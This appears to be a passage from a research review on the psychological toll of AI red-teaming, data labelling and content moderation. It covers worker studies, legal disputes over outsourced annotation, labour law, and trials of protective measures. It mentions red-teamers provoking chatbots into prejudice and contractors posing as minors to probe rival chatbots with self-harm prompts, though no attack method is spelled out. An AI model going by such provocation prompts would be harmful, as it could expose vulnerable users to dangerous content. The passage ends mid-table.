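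The interviews help explain why awareness of stigma rose. Several participants treated the chatbot's answers as a summary of what society secretly thought. One said it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from everyone's data. Others found it hard to argue with prejudice that sounded calm and factual, which is less easy to dismiss than a stranger's rude remarks.

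Five participants' reactions worried the researchers enough that they recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heartbeat and stopped questioning what the chatbot said. Two felt hurt and tense and feared for their own futures, and another two felt drained and ashamed. One of the five had told the researchers beforehand that the stereotype did not bother him at all. He kept drawing on his own experiences to try to get the chatbot to call people like him inferior. Every attack failed, and he felt ashamed of trying. Asking people in advance how sensitive they are to a subject may not identify those who will struggle with it.

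Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Many had rarely been able to talk openly about this prejudice and welcomed the chance. Wanting to continue is not evidence that the work was harmless, because a task can be both absorbing and painful. This is a problem for anyone who relies on volunteers to decide when they have had enough.

The study's largest weakness is that it had no control group. Distress could plausibly have risen because the chatbot insulted the participants' own group, because hostile text upsets most people, or because the task was difficult and unfamiliar. Park et al. (2025) found in *HateBuffer* that people's mood worsened after a session moderating hate speech, though they had not provoked it. Kim's participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who felt more frustrated with the task also had larger rises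 in negative emotions. To separate these causes, researchers would need one group that provoked prejudice against groups other than their own and another that did an equally hard task with harmless text.

The timing of the measurements is another limitation. Participants completed the second set of questionnaires immediately after the attacks, before the meditation and debriefing, when distress was probably near its peak, and the researchers did not measure it again. They gave everyone contact details for free counselling for a week, and nobody reported lasting distress, but people do not always report it. The study is good evidence that a single session can upset people who belong to the targeted group, but it does not show whether the effect lasts until the next morning or builds up in someone who does this every day.

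### Hours of exposure and guilt about success

The main source on people who do the work every day is the 2023 research by Zhang and colleagues. Their survey included only nine red-teamers, four of whom did no other content work, and seven of their 22 interviewees did red-teaming. Replacing one or two people could noticeably change any figure for this group.

Red-teamers worked with harmful content for a median of 1.5 hours at a time, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole sample. Their weekly hours were also shorter, as described earlier. But the content was at least as bad. Eight of the nine red-teamers had dealt with hate speech, self-harm and misinformation. One interviewee described having to generate "the worst of the worst of the Internet" as well as sift through it.

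Across the whole sample, people with longer exposure tended to sleep worse. The correlation with poor sleep was 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for hours without a break, so weekly hours could account for about 13 per cent of the variation in sleep and hours without a break for about 18 per cent. Long unbroken stretches may be worth avoiding even if the weekly total stays the same. The survey can't show that exposure caused the poor sleep, because people who work long hours may sleep badly in any job. Average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

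Everyone surveyed had access to professional support such as therapy, and 48 of the 67 had used it, but only five of the nine red-teamers had. One interviewee did not feel affected enough to go. Another said the sessions were not open to vendors (staff supplied by outside companies).

Unlike content moderators, who remove abuse, red-teamers do their job well when they get a model to produce it. This helps to explain why, as Zhang and colleagues found, success can make red-teamers feel worse about themselves. Someone who spends the morning imitating a racist may dislike having been good at it, even while knowing it was an act. Pendse and colleagues connect such feelings to the psychologist Tory Higgins's theory that guilt, shame and anxiety arise when people see a gap between who they are and who they think they ought to be.

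Similar feelings appear in the other projects. One person who probed Sparrow wrote that they felt bad about some of the things they had said and wanted the researchers to know they didn't believe those things. DeepMind then changed its instructions to say that it understood this. In the Korean study, one participant felt guilty about inventing experiences of discrimination and hesitated to write things that conflicted with her values. Another said her attack had succeeded so well that it made her angry. A third felt more relief when the chatbot resisted her attack than when the attack worked.

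These accounts show that guilt occurs, but not how common it is. When Zhang and colleagues presented their findings in workshops with 14 content workers, moral injury was among the three problems participants were least likely to recognise as accurate. Only one participant identified as an AI tester, so the workshops provide little evidence about red-teamers. There is also no good evidence that more successful red-teamers suffer more. Kim and colleagues write that task performance was linked to psychological costs, but the correlations they report are with effort and frustration, not with the number of successful attacks.

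One detail from the interviews suggests that who writes the prompts matters for red-teamers' well-being. Some red-teamers sent the model prompts from a prepared list and then judged its answers. They still had to read those answers, but one of them found the list reassuring because it let them think, "I didn't come up with this."

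## Workers' accounts, employers' duties and legal claims

Most public knowledge about managers shortening workers' breaks, or workers being afraid to tell a therapist about their job, comes from workers' own accounts and legal disputes. Questionnaires can record that someone sleeps badly, but they rarely record these details.

Interviews can also reveal exposure that a survey would miss. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan labeler who annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day, then started a second job writing sexual messages to strangers who were using AI "sex bots". A survey by either employer would have covered only part of his exposure. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes another worker, identified as Wabe, who began seeing his friends' faces in the shadows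 a few weeks after he started moderating Facebook posts. Gauthier and colleagues required three months' experience, so they could not have included him at that point.

Workers' accounts can establish that a practice exists or that an injury can occur, especially when documents or unconnected witnesses support them, but not how common either is. The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) lists PTSD and substance dependency among the harms these workers described. As with surveys of moderators, self-selection could bias these accounts in either direction, and some of the worst affected workers may stay silent because they have signed a confidentiality agreement or need a work permit.

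Court records are weak in a different way, because a complaint is only one side's version of events until a judge tests the evidence. If the parties settle, the case usually ends before that happens.

### Covalen's annotators in Dublin

Covalen is an outsourcing company with an estimated 2,000 workers in Ireland, who moderate content and train AI, mainly for Meta. In July 2025, the Irish news site The Journal published an investigation about the people training Llama, Meta's language model. Its article *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk* summarises the findings. Workers had to pretend to be suicidal people or paedophiles so that Llama would learn not to respond to requests from such people. They described the work as increasingly distressing and said they had lost meal entitlements and time for wellness breaks.

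Meta replied that it required outsourcing firms to provide on-site support, such as access to mental health resources. This doesn't contradict the workers' accounts, since a company can offer counselling and still cut breaks.

A former annotator gave a similar account in the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*. She had written prompts and responses for Meta's AI for 14 months and said trainers had to "think like a predator". She spoke anonymously and may also have been one of The Journal's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

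The best-documented part of the case is a project called Cannes, which WIRED revealed in June 2026. Covalen managed hundreds of contractors who set up accounts with false birth dates and posed as under-18s, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. They sent prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, and hundreds more were about eating disorders. In one prompt, the contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old and asked where to buy pills.

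Meta called this responsible, standard safety testing and said it did not use such comparisons to train its own models. Covalen did not respond to WIRED. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* adds that the documents do not show what Meta did with the replies. If Meta's account is right, Cannes was not interactive training, because the contractors' work did not change the systems they were testing. The task was still much like red-teaming.

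The spreadsheets are good evidence of what people had to write, but evidence of how it affected them is much thinner and comes from a few former contractors. One said that colleagues feared they might be creating or storing abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the material did not amount to soliciting child sexual abuse material or to illegal obscenity, but the contractors probably had no such reassurance at the time. Fear of having done something wrong could plausibly lead to moral injury, though nobody has measured it in this group.

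Many of the annotators then faced losing their jobs. In November 2025, Covalen put more than 400 roles at risk, over 310 of them in AI annotation, and said it would pay only the legal minimum for redundancy. About 300 people eventually lost their jobs, according to RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*. On 27 April 2026, six days after WIRED last found Cannes still active, Covalen announced that another 720 roles were at risk, more than 500 of them in annotation, according to The Journal. If all 720 went, the two rounds would remove about half of the original workforce.

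Covalen said it was consulting and supporting the affected teams, and that all employees could use its assistance programme. The programme is less helpful to people whose jobs are ending, because symptoms can outlast a job. Meta said it would rely less on outside suppliers as it deployed more advanced AI to enforce its content rules.

Workers took industrial action in January and protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters in May. Their dispute is over redundancy pay and union recognition. No court has found in this dispute that the work injured anyone, and the claims of psychological harm rest on the workers' own accounts.

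### Sama's work for OpenAI and Meta

In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that Kenyan workers had labelled abusive text for OpenAI through Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. OpenAI used their labels to build a tool that detects such text. The work was closer to fixed labelling than to interactive training, since the labels did not change what the workers read next.

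All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally and that pressure to be productive left little time for counselling. They reported reading 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the figure at 70 and said that individual and group therapy was available at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure would be limited. It also said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

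In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on products of Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*). That July, four former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions. OpenAI told AFP (2025) that it has strict rules on workplace safety and fair pay for subcontractors, and that it acts when subcontractors break them.

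In the two main Kenyan lawsuits over Facebook, moderators sued Meta and its contractors. These cases are evidence about moderation and do not test what OpenAI owed its labelers. People often confuse them with OpenAI's labeling project. For example, *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) says that Sama workers who annotated material for Meta and OpenAI filed suits over PTSD, depression and anxiety.

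Daniel Motaung filed the first of these cases in May 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, he alleges that Sama paid him about $2.20 an hour to review posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job advert had not warned him about such content. Sama called the allegations inaccurate.

The second case began in March 2023, after Meta moved its Nairobi moderation from Sama to another contractor, Majorel, and Sama declared about 260 moderators redundant. About 185 of them sued over their dismissal. They also alleged that Majorel, on Meta's instructions, would not hire them. Meta mainly argued that it had not employed them and that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company.

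The second case has produced several rulings, which decide different things:

- **Interim order, 2023.** A judge restored the moderators' jobs for the time being and ordered Meta to provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care", as *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling* reports. Despite that headline, an interim order protects people until trial and does not decide who caused an injury.
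- **Contempt ruling, December 2023.** Settlement talks had collapsed in October after the moderators rejected an offer as too low. DW's *Kenya* (2023) reports that the court then found Meta not in contempt for failing to pay them, because it had not deliberately defied the court.
- **Appeal, September 2024.** Meta lost its attempt to stop both Kenyan cases on grounds of jurisdiction. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that both companies defended their employment practices. The appeal decided that the claims could go ahead, not that they were true.
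- **Ruling for the moderators, April 2026.** The labour court had postponed its rulings in both cases in February. Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) summarises a report from 27 April that it had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators over alleged violations of labour rights. The summary gives no remedy, and a win on dismissal would not necessarily mean that the court accepted the claims of psychological injury.

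Many of the moderators may still be waiting for money. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was calling for compensation for the affected workers. In a separate claim, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*), though the amount sought is not evidence of how much harm they suffered.

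In December 2024, The Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the former moderators. Because these people were suing over the job, their diagnoses can't show how common PTSD is among all moderators.

### Scale AI and earlier US claims

Scale AI is a US company that supplies training data through platforms such as Outlier, where people around the world work as independent contractors. Six US contractors sued Scale AI in a federal court in California in January 2025, TechCrunch reported. They alleged that they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without proper psychological protection. They also said the company had misled them about the job and that they had developed conditions such as PTSD.

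Scale AI said it notified people of sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and offered wellness programmes. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on the claims, so they are best treated as allegations. The claims are unusually relevant because the plaintiffs describe writing harmful prompts, whereas most earlier cases concern people who viewed posts.

In the best-known settlement in this field, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to people who had moderated its content in the United States. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement left open whether it was legally responsible for anyone's illness.

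The contractors' status affects their legal protection as well as their pay. The main US workplace safety law protects employees, and the general duty it places on employers concerns hazards likely to cause death or serious *physical* harm. A contractor with a psychological injury therefore gets little help from it and may have to rely on a private lawsuit.

### How contracts can make harm worse

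Subcontracting can leave nobody clearly responsible for workers' health. The client usually decides what material the model needs and can change the deadline. The contractor hires people, sets their shifts and arranges counselling. When workers have complained, OpenAI and Meta have both pointed to their contractors' duties. But contractors depend on the client's budget and may have little power to refuse its instructions.

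It is also hard to find out which annotation services work for which technology companies. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name the annotation services they used. A worker with symptoms may therefore not know which company to complain to, and a regulator may not know which workplace to inspect.

Clients can also end a contract or move the work. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In Spain, the outsourcing company Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 when its moderation contract with Meta ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union is asking a court in Barcelona to cancel the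 layoffs, which it calls retaliation for workers exercising their rights. Larger unions had agreed to the redundancy terms. Even if the retaliation claim fails, other workers may conclude that complaining is risky.

Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from seeking help. A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* had nightmares about the content but feared that discussing it in therapy would break the agreement. Jacobin is a campaigning socialist magazine and this is one person's account, but it shows how workers could avoid therapy because they believe an agreement might forbid it, even if it does not. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that such agreements often threaten harsh penalties for speaking out.

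Companies have legitimate reasons for confidentiality. Annotators may see users' private messages, unreleased models or instructions that would help someone get around a safety system. An agreement can protect all of these and still state plainly that workers may describe their work to a doctor, therapist, lawyer, union or regulator.

Strict timekeeping and quotas can make breaks useless. In the Business Post's *Moderators work in conditions without proper psychiatric support, micromanaged by algorithms*, a Facebook moderator in Ireland, hired through Covalen's parent company CPL, said that staff had to account for every minute and used wellness breaks to go to the toilet. Piecework has a similar effect even without a supervisor. AFP describes a Venezuelan labeler in Colombia who works on five platforms, earning 5 to 25 US cents per task and nothing when she rests.

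An annotator who has the right to refuse a distressing task may not dare to use it if losing the job would have serious consequences. In Ireland, a migrant on a general employment permit has six months to find a new job after redundancy, according to the Irish Examiner. Former Covalen workers also face a six-month "cooling-off" period that keeps them from working for Meta's other suppliers. For a permit holder, this can rule out the employers most likely to want their experience for the whole time they have to find work. Workers who have been there less than two years also get no statutory redundancy pay.

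Freelancers can lose access to work without a redundancy process. One Outlier worker told AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, that the platform suspended their account and never paid them the $20 to $30 they had earned. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that the company replied to the allegations but did not answer specific questions. Although this account concerns pay rather than trauma, someone who has seen a platform do this may hesitate to skip tasks or report distress.

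### What employers owe in Ireland and Kenya

Ireland's Safety, Health and Welfare at Work Act 2005 requires employers to protect their employees' health as far as is reasonably practicable. It defines injury to include damage to a person's mental condition. Employers must identify hazards, assess the risks in writing and organise work safely. For a team that writes prompts in the role of child abusers, a proper assessment would have to consider how long people do this work, how severe the material is and whether they can stop. A counselling line would not be enough if the shifts themselves were causing the harm.

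Covalen owes this duty to its employees. Meta's duties are narrower, but using a contractor does not remove them. Under the Act, an employer must also avoid exposing other people at its place of work to risk, and employers who share a workplace must cooperate on safety. The Journal reports that Covalen's staff work in a Meta building, so these rules could apply. It is less clear how far the rules cover the content of the prompts, as opposed to the premises and the way people work there.

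Winning damages is harder than showing that an employer managed risk badly. An Irish employee generally has to prove that they have a recognised psychiatric injury, that the work caused it, and that the employer should have foreseen it. Distress alone is not enough, nor is a high score on a screening questionnaire. Foreseeability should become easier to prove as more research and testimony about this work appear.

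Irish law also limits confidentiality agreements. The Protected Disclosures Act 2014 voids any clause that would stop a worker from properly reporting a danger to health or safety, and it covers contractors and agency staff as well as employees. Because the Act is meant for reporting wrongdoing, it leaves some doubt about what workers may tell a therapist.

AFP reports that Kenya has no law specifically on data annotation. However, its Occupational Safety and Health Act 2007 requires whoever runs a workplace to protect everyone who works there. The Act should cover labelers in an office such as Sama's, whatever their contracts say, but it is much harder to apply to someone who labels at home for a platform based abroad.

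Crowdworkers are in the weakest position in both countries. Platforms normally treat them as self-employed, so they have to assess their own risks even though they can't see the next task in advance. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AFP that most data labelers are freelancers or on short contracts and have none of the protections employees get. Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants a code of conduct that would give labelers employment contracts, the right to breaks, and psychological support when they see harmful content.

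An EU directive on platform work could help some of the workers in Ireland. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also assess the psychosocial risks of the software they use to monitor and manage their workers, and must not use it to put workers under undue pressure. These safety rules protect only people who have, or are presumed to have, an employment relationship. They also apply only to work done in the EU, so they would not cover a freelancer in Nairobi who was sent the same prompts.

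## Trials of measures that reduce psychological harm

The most direct way to protect people who review disturbing material is to show them less of it. Researchers have tested this mainly with images, often by hiring people online to act as content moderators for less than an hour. The best of these experiments assign safeguards at random, so the results don't depend on who chose to use them, but such a short session can't reproduce months in the job. The evidence below on counselling, limits on hours and other workplace measures comes from surveys, before-and-after comparisons and professional advice, which make it harder to tell whether a measure itself caused any improvement.

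### Greyscale and blurred images

Blood stands out less in black and white, and blurring hides the details of a wound. Software can make either change automatically, and Meta offers both to its moderators.

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports a trial of greyscale and blurred images with moderators who were reviewing real content for Google. The moderators worked normally for two weeks, then spent two weeks with either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37). They could switch a greyscale image back to colour, or reveal a blurred one by moving the mouse over it. Greyscale increased positive feelings such as enthusiasm, while blurring reduced them and irritated people. Neither changed negative feelings such as fear, so greyscale may have made the work more pleasant without making it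 less upsetting. Because everyone saw the ordinary images first, a change in the material or the workplace between the two periods could explain the results.

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, gave people finer control over the blur. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, each of whom sorted nine images into categories such as pornographic, violent and safe. Some groups saw the images unblurred, or with a medium or strong blur that they couldn't change. Others started with a strong blur and had one of these controls:

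- a slider that adjusted the blur across the whole image
- a click that permanently revealed a small area
- a "hover" control that revealed a small area only while the mouse was over it

Accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower with the medium fixed blur than with unblurred images, and 27 points lower with the strong one. None of the three controls significantly reduced accuracy or speed, and accuracy with hover was almost the same as without blur.

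The effects on well-being were mixed. With hover, 7 of 38 people (18 per cent) agreed that the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 12 of the 30 (40 per cent) who saw unblurred images. With the click control, 51 per cent agreed, perhaps because people had to click so often. The slider increased positive feelings, but none of the controls significantly reduced negative ones. The groups were small, and people had done the work for only about 14 minutes when they guessed how a full day of it would feel.

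Das and colleagues recommend letting moderators reveal blurred images by hovering the mouse over them. Google's moderators could also reveal images with the mouse, but they disliked the blur. The extra step may be more tiresome for someone who has to uncover hundreds of images a day than for someone who uncovers nine.

*No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research from the same group that found no protection from greyscale or blur. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, either unchanged, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Anxiety rose and mood worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. The participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to them. The number of these intrusive memories didn't differ significantly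 between the groups either.

Another 365 people chose their own format. Seventy per cent kept the images unchanged, and half of them said they wanted to judge accurately. Most people who chose greyscale said it softened the impact, but people who altered the images felt about as bad afterwards as those who didn't. Those who altered them may have been more sensitive to begin with, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one. In both experiments, people who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the hidden details, which might cancel out any benefit. Accuracy barely changed, probably because the researchers had chosen a blur that left the images recognisable.

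An adjustable blur is still worth offering, because it costs little and people can ignore it. But the evidence that it reduces harm is too weak for an employer to treat the blur as a reason to show someone more images.

### Why text is harder to soften

Blurring a photograph can still leave an injury recognizable, but blurring text makes it unreadable. Park et al. explain that images often upset people through an immediate reaction, while hateful text hurts through its meaning. A moderator has to understand that meaning to judge the text.

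Park et al.'s tool, HateBuffer, covers the name of the group under attack with a grey box and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones written by a language model. Moderators can click to see the original words. They tested the tool with 80 people who moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the original comments, and three other groups used some or all of the tool's features.

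People who used the tool rated the comments as less hateful, but they were no less tired and felt no better than the people who read the originals. Accuracy stayed between 75 and 80 per cent in every group, and people who read paraphrases caught slightly more of the hateful comments. In interviews, participants described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

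Paraphrasing suits moderation better than AI training because a moderator only has to decide whether a comment breaks a rule. Someone comparing two chatbot replies may be judging the wording itself, so a milder paraphrase would have them rate something the chatbot never wrote. A red-teamer also needs to see the exact output to plan the next prompt.

Developers can instead reduce how much harmful text each person reads. A classifier can sort text by severity so that people see the worst material in small amounts, as DeepMind's raters did in 2021. But software still handles context and coded language poorly. Park et al. report that X removed more than 2 million hate speech posts in the period covered by its 2024 transparency report, and that automated systems handled only 0.25 per cent of them without human involvement. Severity scores are therefore better for dividing up the work than for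 deciding what is harmful.

Another option is to show labelers summaries instead of full replies. A labeler may be able to tell from a short description that a reply gives instructions for self-harm, without reading the instructions. This works for clear violations but is less useful for borderline cases, which are often the ones developers most need people to judge. The summary may also leave out the detail that matters.

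Rotation divides the same material among more people. Suppose a team of four has enough distressing text to occupy one person full time. Each person could handle a quarter of it every day or all of it for one week in four, with the same total exposure. If daily contact causes most of the harm, as one of the moderator surveys suggests, the weekly rota is better because it gives people three weeks away. But if long unbroken stretches are more harmful, the weekly rota is worse. The existing studies don't show which arrangement is better, so a team that rotates people should check how they are doing under each one.

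### Warnings and the choice to decline

A content warning lets people refuse a task or prepare for it. *Locating Risk* reports interviews with 23 people, 16 in industry and 7 in universities, who design tasks with sensitive content for crowdworkers.

With no standard procedure to follow, many designers guessed what workers could tolerate. One assumed that crowdworkers were already used to harmful content from being online, while another had a research team review the material and agree on how severe it could be. Some thought an accurate task description was enough, and one listed keywords such as "toxicity" to hint at the content. Others named the type of material and the feelings it might cause. One designer's company had guidelines on telling workers about risks but no penalty for ignoring those guidelines.

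Concern about data quality gave designers reasons both for and against protective measures. Some thought that a warning would bias people's answers by suggesting ideas to them, or that screening out vulnerable people would leave too few workers. One decided against limiting a task to people who had agreed to see sensitive content, because the study needed people who would react to it. Another noticed more short, vague answers when a warning had been inadequate, and thought that unprepared workers were holding back. These are designers' impressions from interviews, which can't show how warnings affect data.

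Designers could also miss the people who reacted worst. On one platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end of the task, so anyone who found the task too upsetting and left early never saw the form. One designer got around this by making a form pop up when someone tried to leave.

A warning does little for annotators who can't afford to turn down the task. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes WellLabeled, a project in which four Stanford students met staff at Scale AI and members of Turkopticon, a worker-run organisation that supports people on Mechanical Turk. The students heard about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide without having agreed to it. Some annotators rely on this work as their main income, and a distressing task may be the best-paid one available.

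Zach Robertson, who started the project, also tried annotation. He earned $100 an hour writing difficult reasoning questions for ChatGPT, whereas he had read about contractors elsewhere who received $1 to $2 an hour. He concluded that the most graphic work tends to pay badly, while work that requires expertise pays well. If so, the workers who most need to be free to refuse tasks are also the least able to afford losing the pay.

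Payment rules can make refusing even harder. One designer in *Locating Risk* told workers they could leave at any time without harming their standing, but those who left lost their pay. Suppose a 30-minute task pays $5. A worker who becomes distressed after 20 minutes can leave with nothing or stay another 10 minutes for the full $5, which is three times the task's normal hourly rate. The financial reason to stay grows as the task goes on. Paying workers for the time they have worked removes this pressure.

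WellLabeled recommends that companies explain assignments honestly at the start and let people move to less toxic projects. The advice is sensible, but WellLabeled did not test it. For someone who depends on the income, the offer of another project may matter more than the warning, if it pays about the same.

### Hours, breaks, pay and colleagues

Limits on exposure are a common recommendation. Pendse and colleagues describe how conflict photographers think of traumatic images as a kind of radiation, with a dose they need to monitor. The comparison is useful, but a radiation badge records the dose a person has received, whereas a limit of three hours a day counts an hour of mild insults the same as an hour of descriptions of child abuse. A better limit would count severe material more heavily. Nobody can yet say where to set it, because surveys of moderators give conflicting results on how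 much difference each additional hour makes.

Zhang and colleagues linked long stretches of work without a break to poor sleep, so employers could reasonably start by limiting session length and paying for frequent breaks, which costs little beyond wages for the break time.

What people do in those breaks could also matter, but showing them something cheerful has had mixed results. Park et al. cite an experiment in which people who annotated videos of car accidents had fewer negative emotions if they watched pleasant clips, such as landscapes and baby animals, during breaks. They also cite work by Cook and colleagues that found no benefit from cute and relaxing images during breaks from moderating text. McDonough and colleagues report that when Cook's team tried such breaks with experienced moderators, stress increased. The animals may have drawn on people's capacity for sympathy when it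 was already exhausted. People should probably be free to spend a break as they like.

Hourly pay, which experts recommended to Anthropic, lets people take breaks or skip items without losing income. On crowdwork platforms, a worker's rating can also affect which jobs they get later. Skipping an item should therefore not lower a worker's pay or rating.

Besides its wage cost, penalty-free skipping can increase other reviewers' exposure to harmful material. If half a team skips the worst tenth of the material, the other half has to review twice as much of it, unless the developer drops some items or finds more people. People who never skip may be the least affected, or the least willing to admit that they are struggling. Supervisors can reduce this risk by applying exposure caps to everyone, including those who volunteer to continue.

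The best evidence for team support comes from surveys. Pendse and colleagues cite work by Spence's team in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, though people who feel well may also find it easier to talk. Still, paid time for conversation costs little, and colleagues already know what the work involves. Crowdworkers usually have no colleagues to talk to, which is one reason protections designed for an office rarely reach them.

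### Counselling, resilience training and mental exercises

In the same research by Spence's team, moderators who used mental health services were not significantly less distressed than those who did not. The counselling may still have helped, because people often seek help when they already feel bad, and even effective treatment might only bring them back to the level of colleagues who never needed it. A fair test would compare similar people who did and did not receive counselling, ideally by offering it to some groups before others.

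Many workers avoid these counselling services. According to Pendse and colleagues, some moderators fear that describing the material would traumatise the counsellor. Others don't want to revisit it after work, or suspect that the counsellor will report to their employer. Hiring counsellors who know this kind of work and are independent of the company would address the first and last of these concerns. Pendse and colleagues also suggest journaling and other exercises that don't require people to describe what they saw.

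Resilience training is meant to prepare people before they become ill. McDonough and colleagues summarise a three-month test of one programme for moderators. Burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed stable, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly but remained in the normal range. The training may have kept burnout and stress from rising, or they might not have risen in three months anyway. Telling which would require a comparison with similar moderators who had no training.

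A much simpler technique is to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. Guides for journalists recommend it, and Pendse and colleagues mention it as an option for red-teamers. McDonough and colleagues tested it with 202 people who judged 32 images. They randomly assigned about half of the participants to imagine the glass. These participants described how the glass would look on their own desk and received three reminders during the task.

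Imagining the glass had no effect on mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories, which averaged 9.4 in five minutes with the glass and 9.9 without it. Among people who had such memories, those who had imagined the glass rated them as less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive, but not significantly less distressing. McDonough and colleagues advise against recommending the technique. Their advice is reasonable for employers, who might otherwise rely on it, although the difference in vividness deserves another test.

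Forty of the 100 people who imagined the glass thought it had helped, but their anxiety had risen by an average of 6.2 points on an 18-point range, compared with 3.7 points for the other 60. The more distressed people may have had more reason to want it to work. Users of HateBuffer and people who chose greyscale images also reported benefits that didn't appear in their mood scores. Employers who judge a safeguard only by asking whether staff like it could therefore keep one that does nothing.

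Another technique targets intrusive memories after they have formed. *Locating Risk* lists playing the video game Tetris as a way to disrupt visual flashbacks. In theory, rotating and fitting shapes uses the same limited mental capacity as picturing a scene, so playing can interfere with the memory. This makes the technique more promising for someone who reviews videos than for a red-teamer who feels guilty about something they wrote. It targets only one symptom, and people whose distress continues still need a proper assessment.

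### Stepping out of the attacker's role

Red-teamers often have to imitate people who would create harmful material, so Pendse and colleagues looked for protections in four professions with similar demands: acting, mental health care, conflict photography and content moderation.

Pendse and colleagues cite cases in which actors mistook a character's thoughts for their own or had nightmares about the character's traumas. To prevent this, performers use "de-roling", a routine that reminds them who they are apart from the role, and debriefing, in which they talk with others about how the role felt. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile and username for attacks and close them at the end of the session. They could also think of the attacker they play as a separate person who works beside them. In a group debriefing, the team would discuss how a successful attack felt as well as how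 it worked.

This approach could help with the shame that some red-teamers feel about being good at the job. But unlike an actor, who may play one character for months, a red-teamer might imitate several attackers in an afternoon, and a long routine after each one would be impractical.

Pendse and colleagues borrow the idea of a varied caseload from mental health care. Managers would give each red-teamer a mix of subjects, so that nobody spends every week on child abuse or suicide. This could reduce both exposure and monotony. However, red-teamers would build less expertise in each subject, and someone who has studied one extremist group's language for months will probably find faults that a newcomer misses.

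To notice trouble early, conflict photographers write down how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, sense of purpose and body, then watch for those signs. A red-teamer who did the same might learn that drinking more or doubting the value of the work means they should reduce their exposure. Some newsrooms also have a staff member who understands the culture and can tell people where to get help. On a red team, such a person might notice distress that someone hides behind jokes.

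Content moderators shrink images, and they mute videos because they find that sound makes the material much worse. A red-teamer who tests a voice model can't mute it, though reading a transcript may be enough for some tests. Pendse and colleagues also propose paid peer supporters and regular reports on which safety features resulted from the team's work. They suggest reminding people of the creative and positive things AI produces. Showing cheerful images during breaks has had mixed results, which is a reason to test these reminders before making them routine.

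Pendse and colleagues propose all of these measures but report no trial of them with red-teamers. In the test of imaginary glass, participants acting as moderators looked at images but did not write anything harmful. Kim and colleagues debriefed their South Korean red-teamers but did not measure whether the debriefing helped. A simple trial could randomly assign red-teamers to end their sessions with either de-roling or an ordinary break of the same length, then measure guilt and distress the next day.

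| Measure | Strength of evidence | Known or likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Mixed: better mood in a before-and-after study, no benefit in a randomised experiment | Little or no loss of accuracy |
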